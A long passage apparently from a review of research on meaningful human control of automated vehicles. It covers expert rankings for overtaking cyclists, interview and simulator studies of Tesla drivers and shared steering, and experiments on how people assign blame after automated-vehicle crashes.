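The algorithm can therefore recommend any of the three manoeuvres, depending on how someone describes the most distal reasons. None of these descriptions is obviously wrong, and the proximity scale gives no guidance on which to use.

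### How the experts ranked the three people

The researchers also asked the experts to rank the intentions of the cyclist, the policymaker and the passenger by importance. One expert declined, arguing that law and safety should determine what the vehicle does, not preferences between people. Of the remaining 17, twelve put the cyclist first and the other five put the policymaker first, and nobody put the cyclist last.

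This and the numbers of second and third places are enough to work out the complete rankings. The table also shows what a vehicle would do if it applied each ranking strictly. It would satisfy the most important person first and use the others only to choose between the remaining manoeuvres.

| Ranking | Experts | Resulting manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, passenger, policymaker | 7 | Pass in the opposite lane |
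| Cyclist, policymaker, passenger | 5 | Stay behind |
| Policymaker, cyclist, passenger | 5 | Stay behind |
| Policymaker, passenger, cyclist | 0 | Pass within the lane |

One expert's answers, as the article describes them, do not fit these totals, so a count may be off by one.

The last row ranks the reasons from most distal to most proximal, as the algorithm does, and according to the totals nobody chose it. The most common ranking goes in the opposite direction and matches the order of these three kinds of people in the zebra-crossing hierarchy.

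Experts who put the cyclist first did not necessarily favour proximal reasons as such. The question paired the cyclist with safety and the passenger with punctuality, so they may have thought that safety matters more than being on time. If the passenger had been having a heart attack, the ranking might have been different. Many experts explained their choice by the cyclist's vulnerability, and some pointed out that the vehicle protects the passenger. Neither explanation depends on how close anyone is to the vehicle's behaviour.

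Suryana and colleagues summarise the overall priorities as the safety of vulnerable road users first, general road safety second and individual convenience last. This describes the average well, but only five experts ranked the three people in that order.

The rankings also fit poorly with what the experts said about the manoeuvre. If applied strictly, ten of the 17 rankings would keep the vehicle behind the cyclist. Yet six of the seven experts who stated a preference wanted it to overtake, and at least three of those six seem to have given rankings that would keep it behind.

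Experts could put the cyclist first and still favour overtaking without being inconsistent. The questionnaire assumes that staying behind respects the cyclist's wishes, but several experts thought that being followed could make the cyclist uncomfortable. If overtaking with plenty of room suits the cyclist better, someone can favour it for the cyclist's sake without caring much about the passenger. Ranking the people involved is therefore not enough to choose a manoeuvre without also knowing how well each manoeuvre serves them.

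The questionnaire also asked the experts directly which of the three manoeuvres they preferred. The article and the dissertation chapter analyse only the earlier questions, although the answers to this one would be better evidence than the opinions some experts volunteered.

### Three guidelines

From the interviews, Suryana derives three guidelines for overtaking a cyclist and perhaps for similar everyday situations:

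1. The safety of the most vulnerable road users always comes before the interests of better-protected people, such as passengers.
2. Obeying the law is the default. A vehicle may deviate from it in a carefully limited way if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable road users or harm collective interests, for example by causing confusion or indirect risks, provided that safety is fully maintained.
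3. Any deviation should serve the public good and not only the convenience of the vehicle's occupants.

The preprint allowed vehicles to depart from strict compliance with the law for values such as comfort and efficiency, as long as they remained safe. The later guidelines are stricter and rule out breaking a traffic rule just because a passenger is late for a meeting.

The third guideline may rule out little in practice. Overtaking a slow cyclist nearly always helps the passenger, but it also spares the cyclist a car behind him and shortens any queue. A manufacturer could cite these benefits to justify almost every illegal pass, even if it had programmed the vehicle to save its customers time. A regulator could test that justification by checking whether the vehicle also overtakes when the passenger has no reason to hurry, and whether it stays behind when passing would help only the passenger.

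The condition that safety be "fully maintained" is also difficult to apply. Road authorities often paint double lines where drivers cannot see far enough ahead to overtake safely, and another vehicle may enter an empty lane. Taken literally, the condition would probably forbid crossing double lines. One expert in the preprint observed that a vehicle that accepted no risk might never move. Designers would therefore need to know how much additional risk is acceptable, which the guidelines do not specify.

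### Can a fixed ranking work?

Suryana compares the experts' reasoning to the two-rule algorithm because in both cases some reasons override others. But the experts often reversed the algorithm's order, letting a cyclist's discomfort or the flow of traffic on one road override a law that applies to everyone. Suryana also concludes from the interviews that fixed hierarchies of reasons are hard to implement and that vehicles need a more flexible, context-sensitive method.

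However, the first guideline is a fixed priority, since it always puts the safety of vulnerable people first. The experts' answers therefore count against ranking all reasons by distance, but not against every fixed rule. They better fit a mixed policy that gives strict priority to protecting people from physical harm and has the vehicle weigh legality, comfort and delay against one another. The strict priority depends on what is at stake and who could get hurt.

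Prioritising safety does not always settle what an automated vehicle should do. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind a cyclist, because overtaking is risky. Another cited it as a reason to overtake, because a slow vehicle disrupts traffic and can cause other risks. To resolve this disagreement, they would need to know how far ahead the vehicle can see, how much room it can leave and how drivers behind it are likely to react.

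## What drivers report and how they behave

Experts in the interview study described how automated vehicles should behave. Researchers at Delft have also analysed drivers' reports of how their vehicles do behave, and measured how people steer when the software fails. This research on drivers tests tracking and tracing only at the near end of the proximity scale. It provides little evidence about whether vehicles respond to legislators' reasons, or whether any designer is fit to answer for a crash.

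### When Tesla drivers feel safe

In an early study, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed interviews with Tesla drivers who had access to Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a test version of software that can also handle city streets. Despite its name, FSD Beta is a level 2 system that the driver must supervise. Tesla's instructions warned that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

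Researchers had interviewed 103 drivers about safety, trust and everyday use, without mentioning meaningful human control. Suryana and colleagues used 99 of these interviews. A program searched the transcripts for words about driving tasks, such as "brake", and words about safety or trust, such as "relax" or "rely". It kept passages in which both kinds of word appeared within 20 words of each other, not counting very common words.

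The researchers then judged from each passage whether the vehicle had tracked the driver's reason, which here means that it had carried out the task as the driver wanted. They also judged whether the driver felt safe or unsafe, and trusted or distrusted the system. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the number of cases in which the vehicle tracked the driver's reason, and the second is the number in which it did not.

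| Task | Felt safe | Felt unsafe | Trusted it | Lacked trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 / 2 | 0 / 8 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Braking | 19 / 7 | 0 / 21 | 8 / 2 | 1 / 5 |
| Changing lanes | 9 / 4 | 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Keeping in lane | 11 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | 41 / 13 | 0 / 37 | 22 / 2 | 1 / 9 |

Drivers felt positive in 63 of the 64 cases where the vehicle did what they wanted. The exception was a driver who thought the software might brake faster than a human but still felt unable to rely on it. Drivers felt negative in 46 of the 61 cases where the vehicle did not do what they wanted. Many of these involved other traffic, such as a vehicle that accelerated too slowly when joining a motorway.

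In one of the other 15 cases, a driver kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and felt very safe for that reason. The vehicle had braked against the driver's wishes, but it responded reliably to the correction, which is also a form of tracking. Another driver was impressed when the software moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be. Suryana and colleagues counted this lane change as a failure because they considered only tactical and operational reasons. It surprised the driver, but it served the more distal aim of making good progress.

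The overall pattern is weaker evidence than it appears from the numbers, because both judgements usually came from the same passage. A driver who complains that the vehicle "slammed on the brakes" is both describing unwanted behaviour and expressing unease. The study also had no driving data to compare with the drivers' accounts, so it cannot show whether the vehicle was objectively safe.

### What the vehicles tracked

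Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025) published a fuller assessment of the same 99 interviews in a journal article, which Suryana's dissertation later included. The assessment covers tracing as well as tracking, and both FSD Beta and the older Autopilot. It also adds the manufacturer as a more distal actor, but nobody interviewed Tesla's staff. It uses Tesla's published descriptions of its vehicles as a proxy for what the company expects of them.

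To assess tracking, the researchers examined four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance. They concluded that a feature had met the manufacturer's expectations if a driver's account of it matched Tesla's description, and that it had met the driver's expectations if the driver felt safe and trusted it.

Blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance met both sets of expectations in more than 80 per cent of the passages about them. One driver, who had no peripheral vision on the right side, valued the display of nearby vehicles. Another, who had driven 7,500 miles across the United States and back, said Autopilot worked almost flawlessly on the highways. But direct sunlight could blind a camera, and one vehicle drove straight on from a lane that had become a turning lane.

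Emergency braking and collision warnings had more mixed results. They prevented some collisions that drivers had not seen coming. They also reacted to obstacles that did not exist, a fault known as phantom braking, and missed real ones, such as a piece of wood on a highway.

Sometimes a feature worked as Tesla described, but the driver still disliked it. One vehicle warned of a collision with a car that was turning about 200 metres ahead and had plenty of time to clear the road. Another stayed in its lane but passed parked vehicles too closely for the driver's comfort. No driver felt positive about a feature that malfunctioned.

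This seems to contradict the 2024 study, in which drivers often felt safe even though the vehicle had not done what they wanted. The results differ largely because the studies defined tracking differently. In 2024, the researchers compared tracking with feelings of safety, whereas in the later study they used those feelings to measure whether the vehicle tracked the driver's expectations. A driver who felt safe only because she could override bad braking would have counted as an exception in 2024, but under the later definition the vehicle had met her expectations.

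### Whether the drivers satisfied tracing

The researchers assessed only drivers for tracing because Tesla assigns responsibility to them. Before using Autopilot, drivers must agree to keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the vehicle. The researchers took the criteria from Tesla's instructions, and interviewers asked directly about most of them. The table shows how many drivers gave each kind of answer, omitting answers given by fewer than five.

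| Requirement | Answer | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both hands on the wheel | Usually both hands | 39 |
| | Usually one hand | 13 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 16 |
| Stay alert | Watches the surroundings | 17 |
| | Less alert on highways | 7 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 26 |
| Be ready to correct the vehicle | Ready to steer | 19 |
| | Ready to use the pedals | 10 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 28 |
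| Remain responsible | Agrees | 19 |

Drivers tended to be more careful with FSD Beta, which they considered riskier, than with Autopilot on a highway. The more they trusted a system, the less prepared they were to intervene. Some satisfied Autopilot's hands-on-wheel check by resting the weight of one hand on the wheel, or by jiggling the wheel when a prompt appeared.

The requirements about hands and alertness were meant to measure drivers' knowledge, but the answers mostly describe their habits. A driver who keeps one hand on the wheel may still know the rule. The criteria also don't properly test whether drivers understand what the software can do, which is central to tracing.

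The drivers who discussed responsibility accepted it, but sometimes in a limited sense. One reasoned that blaming Autopilot would fail in court, which shows an awareness of legal liability but not necessarily a sense of moral responsibility.

Suryana concludes that Tesla's systems "do not fully satisfy" the requirements of meaningful human control. Tracking fails too often in glare, in bad weather and on roads with faded markings, and drivers' attention is too inconsistent for tracing. Suryana concedes that this conclusion was foreseeable, because Tesla gives the driver all formal responsibility while the software's decisions remain opaque. The findings about where control fails are more useful. For example, drivers relax on highways, so Suryana suggests that reminders to hold the wheel should be stricter there than in cities.

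The evidence supports the conclusion about tracking better than the one about tracing, because tracing requires only one suitable person and the study tested only drivers. An engineer at Tesla might satisfy the condition even if every driver failed it, although Calvert and colleagues had judged that designers fail it too. All the interviewees used the same company's vehicles, mostly in North America, and no second researcher checked how their answers were classified.

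### Steering together or taking turns

Interviews depend on what drivers notice and remember. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, recorded people's driving in a simulator and asked them about it after each trip. The study compared two ways of dividing the steering between a driver and level 2 software.

In haptic shared control, the driver and the software turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver feels the software's force through it. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The software lets go when the driver applies more than a small force, and gradually resumes steering more than a second after she stops pushing. Commercial systems have differed in a similar way. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) found that lane-centring software from Ford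 and Nissan stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, but software from Tesla and General Motors did not.

The 24 participants were students and researchers at Delft, aged 23 to 36. They wore virtual reality headsets and drove along a two-lane country road at a fixed speed of 50 kilometres an hour. They could steer but not brake or accelerate. Nine slower vehicles were travelling in the same direction, so participants repeatedly had to overtake by entering the opposite lane, where five vehicles were coming the other way.

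After four practice runs, each participant drove once without automation and then four times in each automated mode, in random order. The software followed a pre-recorded path. Once in every automated trip, this path led towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the vehicle would hit the motorcyclist unless the participant intervened. The researchers had told participants that the software was unfinished and that they needed to step in when it behaved unsafely.

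After each automated trip, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from a list of properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had derived from tracking and tracing. They concerned having sufficient control, feeling understood by the vehicle, understanding it, working together with it and feeling responsible for the driving. The other two concerned safety and trust.

George and colleagues also calculated nine measures of the driving, including how long participants took to react to the failure, the greatest force they applied to the wheel, the smoothness of the path and the number of takeovers. Another measure, steering conflict, was how strongly the driver and the software pushed in opposite directions.

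### How the two modes compared

George and colleagues predicted eight differences in driving between the modes and found four. With shared control, participants reacted faster, applied a lower maximum force, took over more often and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. The time-to-collision result is the least certain. An earlier version of the analysis, in Suryana's dissertation, used a stricter threshold to account for the eight tests, and this result did not meet it.

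The differences in reaction time and takeovers may partly reflect how the researchers measured them. In traded control, a takeover began when the driver pushed hard enough to switch the software off. In shared control, it began whenever the driver and the software started to push against each other. The definition of when a reaction started differed in the same way. These events are not equivalent, so the counts alone do not prove that shared control kept drivers more engaged.

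Participants also rated shared control more highly. The table gives the dissertation's estimates, which appear to be in points on the ten-point scale. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the modes were the same.

| Rating | Traded control compared with shared control | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | −1.03 | < 0.001 |
| The vehicle understood me | −0.38 | 0.15 |
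| I understood the vehicle | −0.85 | < 0.001 |
| We were working together | −0.79 | 0.004 |
| I felt responsible | −0.28 | 0.21 |
| I felt safe | −1.17 | < 0.001 |
| I trusted the vehicle | −0.68 | 0.02 |

George and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory because they had not predicted them. They also deliberately kept their versions of the two modes simple. Traded control lacked the audible warnings that a commercial system might give, which could explain why participants found its handovers abrupt.

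### Whether driving data match the ratings

The researchers then asked whether the driving data could predict the ratings. For each rating *y*, they fitted a model of the form

*y* = *a* + *u* + *b* × *mode* + *c*₁*m*₁ + … + *c*₉*m*₉ + *error*

Here *a* is the average level and *u* is the participant's tendency to give high or low ratings. *Mode* distinguishes traded from shared control, *m*₁ to *m*₉ are the driving measures, and each *c* shows how a rating changes with one measure when the others stay the same.

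George and colleagues predicted 15 links between driving measures and ratings, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the vehicle understood her (*c* = −0.34, *p* = 0.001). This result would remain significant after a correction for 15 tests, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003.

Another link was statistically significant, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. Participants who reacted more slowly to the failure reported more control (*c* = 0.24, *p* = 0.014). George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may make the driver more aware of her own influence. They doubt that feeling in control made participants complacent and slow to react, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. But the model already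 adjusts for the mode, so a difference between the modes does not rule out complacency within each of them. The result would not remain significant after correction for 15 tests, so it may be due to chance.

The exploratory results warrant similar caution. Suryana's dissertation shows 189 coefficients across all seven ratings, with the modes analysed together and separately. Of these, 16 are significant at the 0.05 level, while chance alone would produce about nine.

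Even the confirmed link concerns drivers' feeling of being understood, which can be mistaken. The software followed a fixed path and did not adapt to anyone. George and colleagues note that designers may be able to create this feeling by tuning the steering forces, without making the software more intelligent. That could make a vehicle more pleasant to drive, but also encourage drivers to trust software that does not track their reasons.

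Low steering conflict can also be a bad sign. When the software steered towards the motorcyclist, a participant who did nothing would have produced no conflict but caused a collision that pushing back would have prevented. In shared control, the exploratory analysis linked more conflict with a stronger sense of control (*c* = 0.39). Steering conflict can therefore show that the driver is trying to steer differently from the software, but it takes further investigation to tell whether low conflict reflects agreement or inattention.

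### What participants wrote about responsibility

At the end of the experiment, participants answered open questions in writing. Many of their comments about control were about how the steering wheel felt. They liked being able to override the software easily, and disliked forces that worked against their intentions or abrupt shifts in steering between themselves and the software. One participant felt less in control because the vehicle's speed was fixed.

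Two researchers grouped the comments into factors that raised or lowered each rating. They initially agreed on 38 of 57 factors and settled the rest by discussion, ending with 47. These factors are useful suggestions for later studies, but several are each based on a single participant's answer.

Participants rated their responsibility highly in both modes, and the study found none of the predicted links between these ratings and the driving data. Their comments show that similar behaviour could have different meanings. One participant felt less responsible in traded control when the wheel could turn by itself, while another felt less responsible in shared control when the software seemed to force a manoeuvre. Responsibility felt stronger during overtaking and weaker on straight or quiet stretches of road. One participant felt more responsible because the system was unfamiliar and hard to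 trust.

George and colleagues suggest that telling drivers about their responsibility beforehand was enough for them to internalise it. The drivers may instead have just repeated the instructions. A driver's single statement that she feels responsible is consistent with both explanations, and it doesn't show whether she could have fulfilled that responsibility.

In a proposition accompanying the dissertation, Suryana goes much further than these comments and claims that drivers will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Designing vehicles to maintain that perception would be hard to reconcile with safety, and George and colleagues warn that making drivers intervene more often may conflict with safe vehicle behaviour.

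### Why behaviour alone cannot establish tracing

Suryana concludes that driving data can capture parts of tracking, at least during particular events, but that researchers cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone. The statistics offer only modest support for this, because the evidence on tracking is mainly one confirmed link, and an experiment with 24 people could easily have missed links between behaviour and responsibility. George and colleagues say that a driver's sense of control does not prove that she has control.

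A better argument for the conclusion about tracing is that two drivers can steer in exactly the same way while only one of them understands the software and accepts responsibility for it. A Tesla driver who rests a hand on the wheel to silence a prompt may produce the same sensor reading as one who is watching the road. More precise wheel measurements would not fully solve this problem, because tracing also depends on what a person knows and what she thinks she owes to others.

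Behaviour can still be evidence against tracing. A driver who repeatedly fails to react in time lacks the practical ability that her role requires, whatever she says about her responsibility. Driving data can therefore help rule a person out, but to find out whether she qualifies, researchers also have to test her understanding and ask how she sees her role. The evaluation cascade table requires both kinds of judgement.

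### What a study of designers or regulators would measure

George and colleagues recommend including designers, regulators and other road users in future studies. Reaction times and steering forces would be of little use for studying designers and regulators, who act months or years before a trip. Researchers would have to study their decisions and the effects of those decisions across many vehicles.

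Researchers could test how well vehicles track designers' intentions by recording what a team wants a software update to achieve, then comparing the vehicles' behaviour before and after it. If the team wants vehicles to leave cyclists more room, they should do so even on roads the engineers did not test. This would be better than using Tesla's published descriptions, which may differ from what its engineers intended. For regulators, researchers could test whether vehicles change their behaviour when a rule changes, and how long this takes.

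Tracing would require testing what designers and regulators know. Designers could predict how their software will behave in unfamiliar situations and how quickly ordinary drivers will take over, and researchers could check these predictions in a simulator. Regulators could explain what a manufacturer's safety evidence does and does not establish. Both groups should also say what they would have to answer for after a crash, and researchers should check whether each group has the authority to correct a known fault.

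Researchers would need to ask designers, regulators and drivers the same questions and keep each person's answers together, because combining different people's scores can hide a failure of tracing.

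## Whom people blame after a crash

In experiments, psychologists have asked thousands of people whom they blame when an automated vehicle crashes. Participants usually judged both someone near the crash, such as a driver, and someone further away, such as a manufacturer or a government, so their answers show how people divide responsibility between near and distant actors. The psychologists did not design the experiments to test the proximity scale, and none of the experiments measured how close anyone's reasons were to the vehicle's behaviour.

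Whether a driver deserves blame depends on what she did, what she knew and what she could have done, not on how many people blame her. Public opinion still matters because it can influence legislation and because juries are made up of ordinary people.

### Drivers who could hardly have avoided the crash

Researchers from Delft published an experiment on blame in the journal Scientific Reports in 2022. Each of 250 licensed drivers read one of five versions of a crash story. In every version, a partially automated car has driven itself without trouble for a long time. A dangerous situation then arises, the car signals its driver, Robyn, to take over, and she fails to prevent a crash.

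In one version, Robyn is not distracted. In the others, she has been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by using the car's entertainment system or because her mind had wandered. Participants rated how aware she was and how able she was to take control, then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were. The researchers excluded 12 people who failed attention checks.

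Participants rated Robyn's awareness about 31 points lower when she was distracted, and the less aware they thought she was, the less able they thought she was to take control. Yet they held her about 10 points more responsible when she was distracted (99 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 21.5). Whether she had chosen the distraction made no clear difference. Participants assigned about 65 points less responsibility to the car than to Robyn, and about 56 points less to the manufacturer, according to the researchers' statistical model.

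Robyn's ability to avoid the crash hardly affected how responsible participants held her. Each point of ability added an estimated 0.07 points of responsibility (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.23). A 50-point drop in ability would lower her responsibility by 3.5 points, or by 11.5 at the upper end of the interval. Participants also did not shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer when they thought Robyn was less able to act.

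Many participants explained that Robyn was supposed to supervise the car, that she had chosen to use it, or that she had been told in the manual what to expect. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react held her less responsible. The researchers had not told participants how badly people supervise automation, so they leave open whether knowing this would change the answers.

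### The culpability gap

The researchers infer from these results that there is a "culpability gap", in which the driver gets most of the blame although she may not have been able to prevent the crash. They assume that a person's responsibility should not exceed her ability to control the outcome. Participants who gave Robyn a low score for ability often gave her a much higher one for responsibility.

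Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the same term for cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed. In the Delft experiment, people blame the driver, perhaps more than she deserves. Both can happen in the same crash if people blame the driver when nobody deserves blame.

The ratings alone cannot show that the blame is unfair, since that conclusion depends on the assumption about ability. The assumption is plausible for a driver whose mind wanders after a long uneventful stretch, but less so for one who decides to use the entertainment system, because her responsibility may trace back to the choice that reduced her ability. The two scales also have no common unit, so an ability rating of 40 points does not imply that responsibility should be rated at most 40.

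The participants gave similar explanations whether or not Robyn had chosen her distraction, but the researchers are unsure how much attention they paid to this difference. About 80 per cent of the 250 participants had rarely or never driven a partially automated car.

Other research on shared driving gives mixed results. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* explains that in some shared systems a human drives and software intervenes in an emergency, while in others these roles are reversed. Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that people blame the human more than the machine when both make a mistake. But the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that participants in a study of partially automated cars blamed the software and its manufacturer more than the driver. The details of the imagined crash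 may explain some of this disagreement. In the Delft experiment, for example, the car asked Robyn to take over, which may have made the failure seem more hers than the car's.

### Occupants who have no controls

A fully automated (level 5) vehicle can drive anywhere without a human driver and may have no steering wheel or pedals. One would expect people to treat its occupant like a taxi passenger, whom nobody blames for the driver's mistakes. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) tested this in seven experiments, six in China and one in South Korea, with 2,668 participants.

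In the basic version, a vehicle hits a pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road. The person inside is the owner of a level 5 car, a passenger in a level 5 taxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Participants divided ten points of responsibility between this person and another party: the manufacturer for the private car, the manufacturer and operator for the level 5 taxi, and the driver for the ordinary taxi. They did this separately for causing the injury, deserving blame and being legally liable, and the researchers averaged the three answers.

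Participants assigned the three occupants different amounts of responsibility, although none of them could have prevented the crash. When Zhai and colleagues pooled five of the experiments, car owners received 1.07 standard deviations more responsibility than ordinary taxi passengers, and level 5 taxi passengers received 0.67 more. Both differences are substantial, but the occupants still received less responsibility than the other party.

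Asking participants to divide a fixed number of points could have exaggerated the difference, because they could give most of the points to the human driver of an ordinary taxi. But the same pattern appeared in an experiment that used separate ratings from 1 to 10. It also appeared when participants imagined being the occupant, although people usually avoid blaming themselves for accidents.

Two experiments tested whether people mistakenly think that occupants of level 5 vehicles have more control. Before reading about the crash, participants rated statements about the occupant on a seven-point scale, including one that the occupant controlled the whole drive. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three occupants in either country. Participants who thought the occupant had more control tended to assign the occupant more responsibility, with a correlation of 0.41 in China and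 0.21 in South Korea, but perceived control could not explain why they held level 5 occupants more responsible than taxi passengers.

Foresight explained part of the difference. In a further experiment with 369 people, participants agreed more strongly that occupants of level 5 vehicles should have expected such an accident and its consequences. Level 5 owners received about two more points out of ten than ordinary taxi passengers, and foresight accounted for 0.81 points of that gap. Level 5 taxi passengers received about one more point than ordinary taxi passengers, and foresight accounted for 0.48 points.

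This analysis cannot establish which judgement people made first. Someone who already blames the occupant may conclude that she should have seen the crash coming. Zhai and colleagues also point out that real users of these vehicles may be no better able to foresee a crash than other passengers, in which case the judgement reflects a bias against people who use driverless technology.

One experiment moved the person away from the crash, describing someone who had called the vehicle with a phone app and was still waiting for it when it hit the pedestrian. The type of vehicle explained about 2 per cent of the variation in responsibility, compared with 18 per cent in the basic version. People waiting for a level 5 taxi no longer received significantly more responsibility than people waiting for an ordinary one, but owners waiting for their own cars still received 0.70 points more.

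Zhai and colleagues conclude that the effect holds whether or not the occupant is present, but this is true only of owners. They acknowledge that being close to the accident may partly explain their results. They did not measure foresight in this experiment, so another possible explanation is that people expect less of it from someone who is still waiting for a vehicle.

The law can be harsher on owners than the participants were. Zhai and colleagues describe rules in Shenzhen that require the vehicle's owner or user to compensate the victim if nobody is in the driver's seat. The owner or user can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

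### Blame for companies and governments

*Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, a 2020 Australian study by Pöllänen, Read and colleagues, asked 396 people about a wider range of parties. Each participant read about a car that hits a pedestrian at an intersection. The car was manual, partially automated with a driver who had to take over on request, or fully automated without a steering wheel or pedals. The pedestrian either walked away unhurt or died. Participants rated five parties from 1 (no blame) to 7 (a lot of blame), and the average ratings were as follows.

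| Party | Manual | Partially automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or user | 5.28 | 5.43 | 2.54 |
| Pedestrian | 4.25 | 3.60 | 3.71 |
| Vehicle | 1.71 | 3.52 | 4.07 |
| Manufacturer | 1.59 | 4.08 | 5.30 |
| Government | 1.79 | 2.63 | 3.43 |

The type of car explained about 40 per cent of the variation in blame for the manufacturer, 35 per cent for the driver or user and 12 per cent for the government. The manufacturer received much more blame with partial automation than with a manual car, but the driver received no less. Only full automation reduced blame for the person inside. The five blame averages add up to 14.6 for the manual car, 19.3 for the partially automated car and 19.1 for the fully automated car, so partial automation increased total blame.

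Even then, users received an average blame rating of 2.54 on a scale where 1 means no blame. This agrees with the results from China and South Korea, where people without controls were also held partly responsible.

The government received less blame than the manufacturer for every car except the manual one. It was also the only party whose blame clearly rose when the pedestrian died, though the effect was small. Pöllänen and colleagues suggest that participants identified with drivers and pedestrians and so blamed others, but they did not test this. They recruited participants through social media, email lists and a pool of students, and 71 per cent were women. None had experience of fully automated cars.

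*Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compares an automated taxi with a human taxi driver. The 2,647 participants, English speakers from several countries, acted as investigators of a collision at a busy intersection. The taxi had no passengers, and only the other car's driver was hurt. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100, first knowing very little about the crash and again after receiving five more pieces of information.

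| Party | Automated taxi | Human taxi driver |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or driver, first rating | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| Taxi company | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Manufacturer | 65.7 | Not asked |
| Programmer | 70.9 | Not asked |
| Driving instructor | Not asked | 21.1 |
| Victim | 26.3 | 20.9 |

People blamed the taxi company almost twice as much when the taxi was automated. This was the largest difference, at 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 between the vehicle and the human driver in the first rating. By the final rating, blame for the vehicle and the driver did not differ significantly, and the average for the two had risen to 72.9.

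Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the programmer without blaming the vehicle or the company any less. They did not treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided among the parties. People can therefore heavily blame both the vehicle and more distant actors.

The five pieces of information were whether the vehicle or driver wanted the crash, intended it, could foresee it, was good at driving and had tried to prevent it. Blame was slightly higher if the vehicle or driver wanted, intended or could foresee the crash, and slightly lower if the vehicle or driver had tried to prevent it.

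Poor drivers received 4.6 points more blame than good ones, although one might expect people to excuse them. Stojilović and colleagues suspect this is because the study described general driving skill instead of the ability to avoid this particular crash, so the result is weak evidence about control. The company's score should also be treated with some caution, because many participants had read that the automated taxi wanted or intended to crash. This unusual fault may have made its company and programmer seem especially blameworthy.

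### Control, foresight or position?

In most of these experiments, participants blame the nearest person if she is expected to supervise the vehicle, and shift much of the blame to manufacturers if she has no controls. In an earlier study, *Human and machine drivers* (2023), Zhai, Wang and Liu found that people assign less responsibility to humans as automation increases, partly because they think the humans have less control. This pattern held in China and South Korea, whether the crash caused injury or death.

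That is compatible with the experiments on taxi passengers. Control can explain why people blame a supervising driver more than an occupant without a steering wheel, but not why they blame some occupants who lack control more than others. Foresight explains some of those differences.

People seem to base blame on formal rather than actual control. Robyn had a steering wheel and instructions to use it, and participants blamed her even when they thought she could do little with it. One explanation is that people blame whoever failed in a duty, without considering how hard the duty was to fulfil. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports results that fit this explanation. In its experiments, people blamed those who broke a norm more than those who followed it, and did so equally for humans and machines.

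Meier and colleagues also found that the more people blamed either the human or the machine, the less they blamed the other. Participants in Delft did not make this trade-off between Robyn and her car, and in Australia partial automation increased blame for manufacturers without reducing it for drivers. So blaming a company more will not necessarily make people blame its customers less.

Choices made before a trip also affect blame. In a 2018 study by McManus and Rutchick, summarised by Pöllänen and colleagues, participants blamed users of fully automated vehicles less for a fatal crash if the manufacturer had programmed the vehicle than if the users had chosen its priorities themselves. The users were in the same position during the crash in both cases.

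It is harder to tell whether position itself matters. In the Australian survey, the user of a fully automated car was closer to the crash than the manufacturer but received less than half as much blame, so being closer is not enough to attract more blame. But when Zhai and colleagues moved the taxi passenger away from the crash, her additional responsibility disappeared. A better test would compare a supervisor inside the vehicle with a remote one who has the same view, instructions and time to react. If people blamed the supervisor inside more, physical distance would be the likely reason.

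An occupant's lack of control can also make people look more critically at the vehicle. PAVE's *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* summarises research on crashes in which the automated vehicle was not at fault. People noticed that the occupant was not in control and imagined what would have happened if she had been. The researchers wanted to know whether this could make companies liable for crashes their vehicles did not cause.

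*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service personnel, reviews several of these studies and concludes that whom people hold responsible depends on more than physical control. It also cites an analysis of social media comments that blamed publicity about the vehicles as well as drivers and software. Publicity influences what drivers expect long before they have to take over.

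Some evidence suggests that people react to imagined crashes as they do to real ones. Zhai and colleagues cite their own study of public reactions to the Tempe crash, which found that people held the test driver more responsible than Uber. Participants who read about variations of the crash gave similar answers.

### A jury divides the fault

A Miami jury also had to divide responsibility between a near and a distant actor in the case of Naibel Benavides Leon, who died when a Tesla on Autopilot ran a stop sign. The jury found the driver, George McGee, 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

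Tesla argued that McGee's distraction caused the crash and that no level 2 system could have prevented it. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. They also called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla made all these decisions long before McGee dropped his phone. Like the Australian participants who read about a partially automated car, the jurors put most of the responsibility on the driver and some on the manufacturer.

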